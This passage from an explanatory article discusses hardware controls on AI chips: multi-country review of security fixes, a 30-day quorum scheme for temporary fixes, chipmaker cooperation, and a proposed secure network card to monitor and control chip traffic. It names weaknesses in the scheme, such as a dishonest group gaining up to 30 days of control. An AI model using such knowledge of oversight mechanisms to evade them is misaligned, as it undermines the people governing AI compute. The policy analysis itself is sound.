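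Reviewing a fix also means telling six governments about the flaw before most owners have repaired it. Some of those governments have agencies that break into computers, and one of them could use the flaw before the repairs are made. A faster procedure might let the chipmaker and two countries approve a temporary fix that would expire after 30 days unless four countries confirmed it. This would give a dishonest group up to 30 days of control, though everyone could see in the public log what the group had signed.

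The chipmaker might also refuse to take part, and the scheme would be hard to build without its help. Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia, relayed by Newsroom America, suggests that at least for chip tracking, the obstacle is willingness rather than engineering. Governments could encourage cooperation by requiring security features as a condition for exporting chips or selling them to high-security government users, as Petrie and colleagues suggest.

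Petrie and Aarne also sketch a way to proceed with less help. Outside engineers would spend $10 million to $100 million developing a secure network card that could monitor and control the AI chip's traffic. If the card proved easy to fit into existing systems, it could be ready in two to four years. But data center operators would still have to install the cards, and Petrie and Aarne suggest starting by examining two existing products, Amazon's Nitro and Nvidia's ConnectX.
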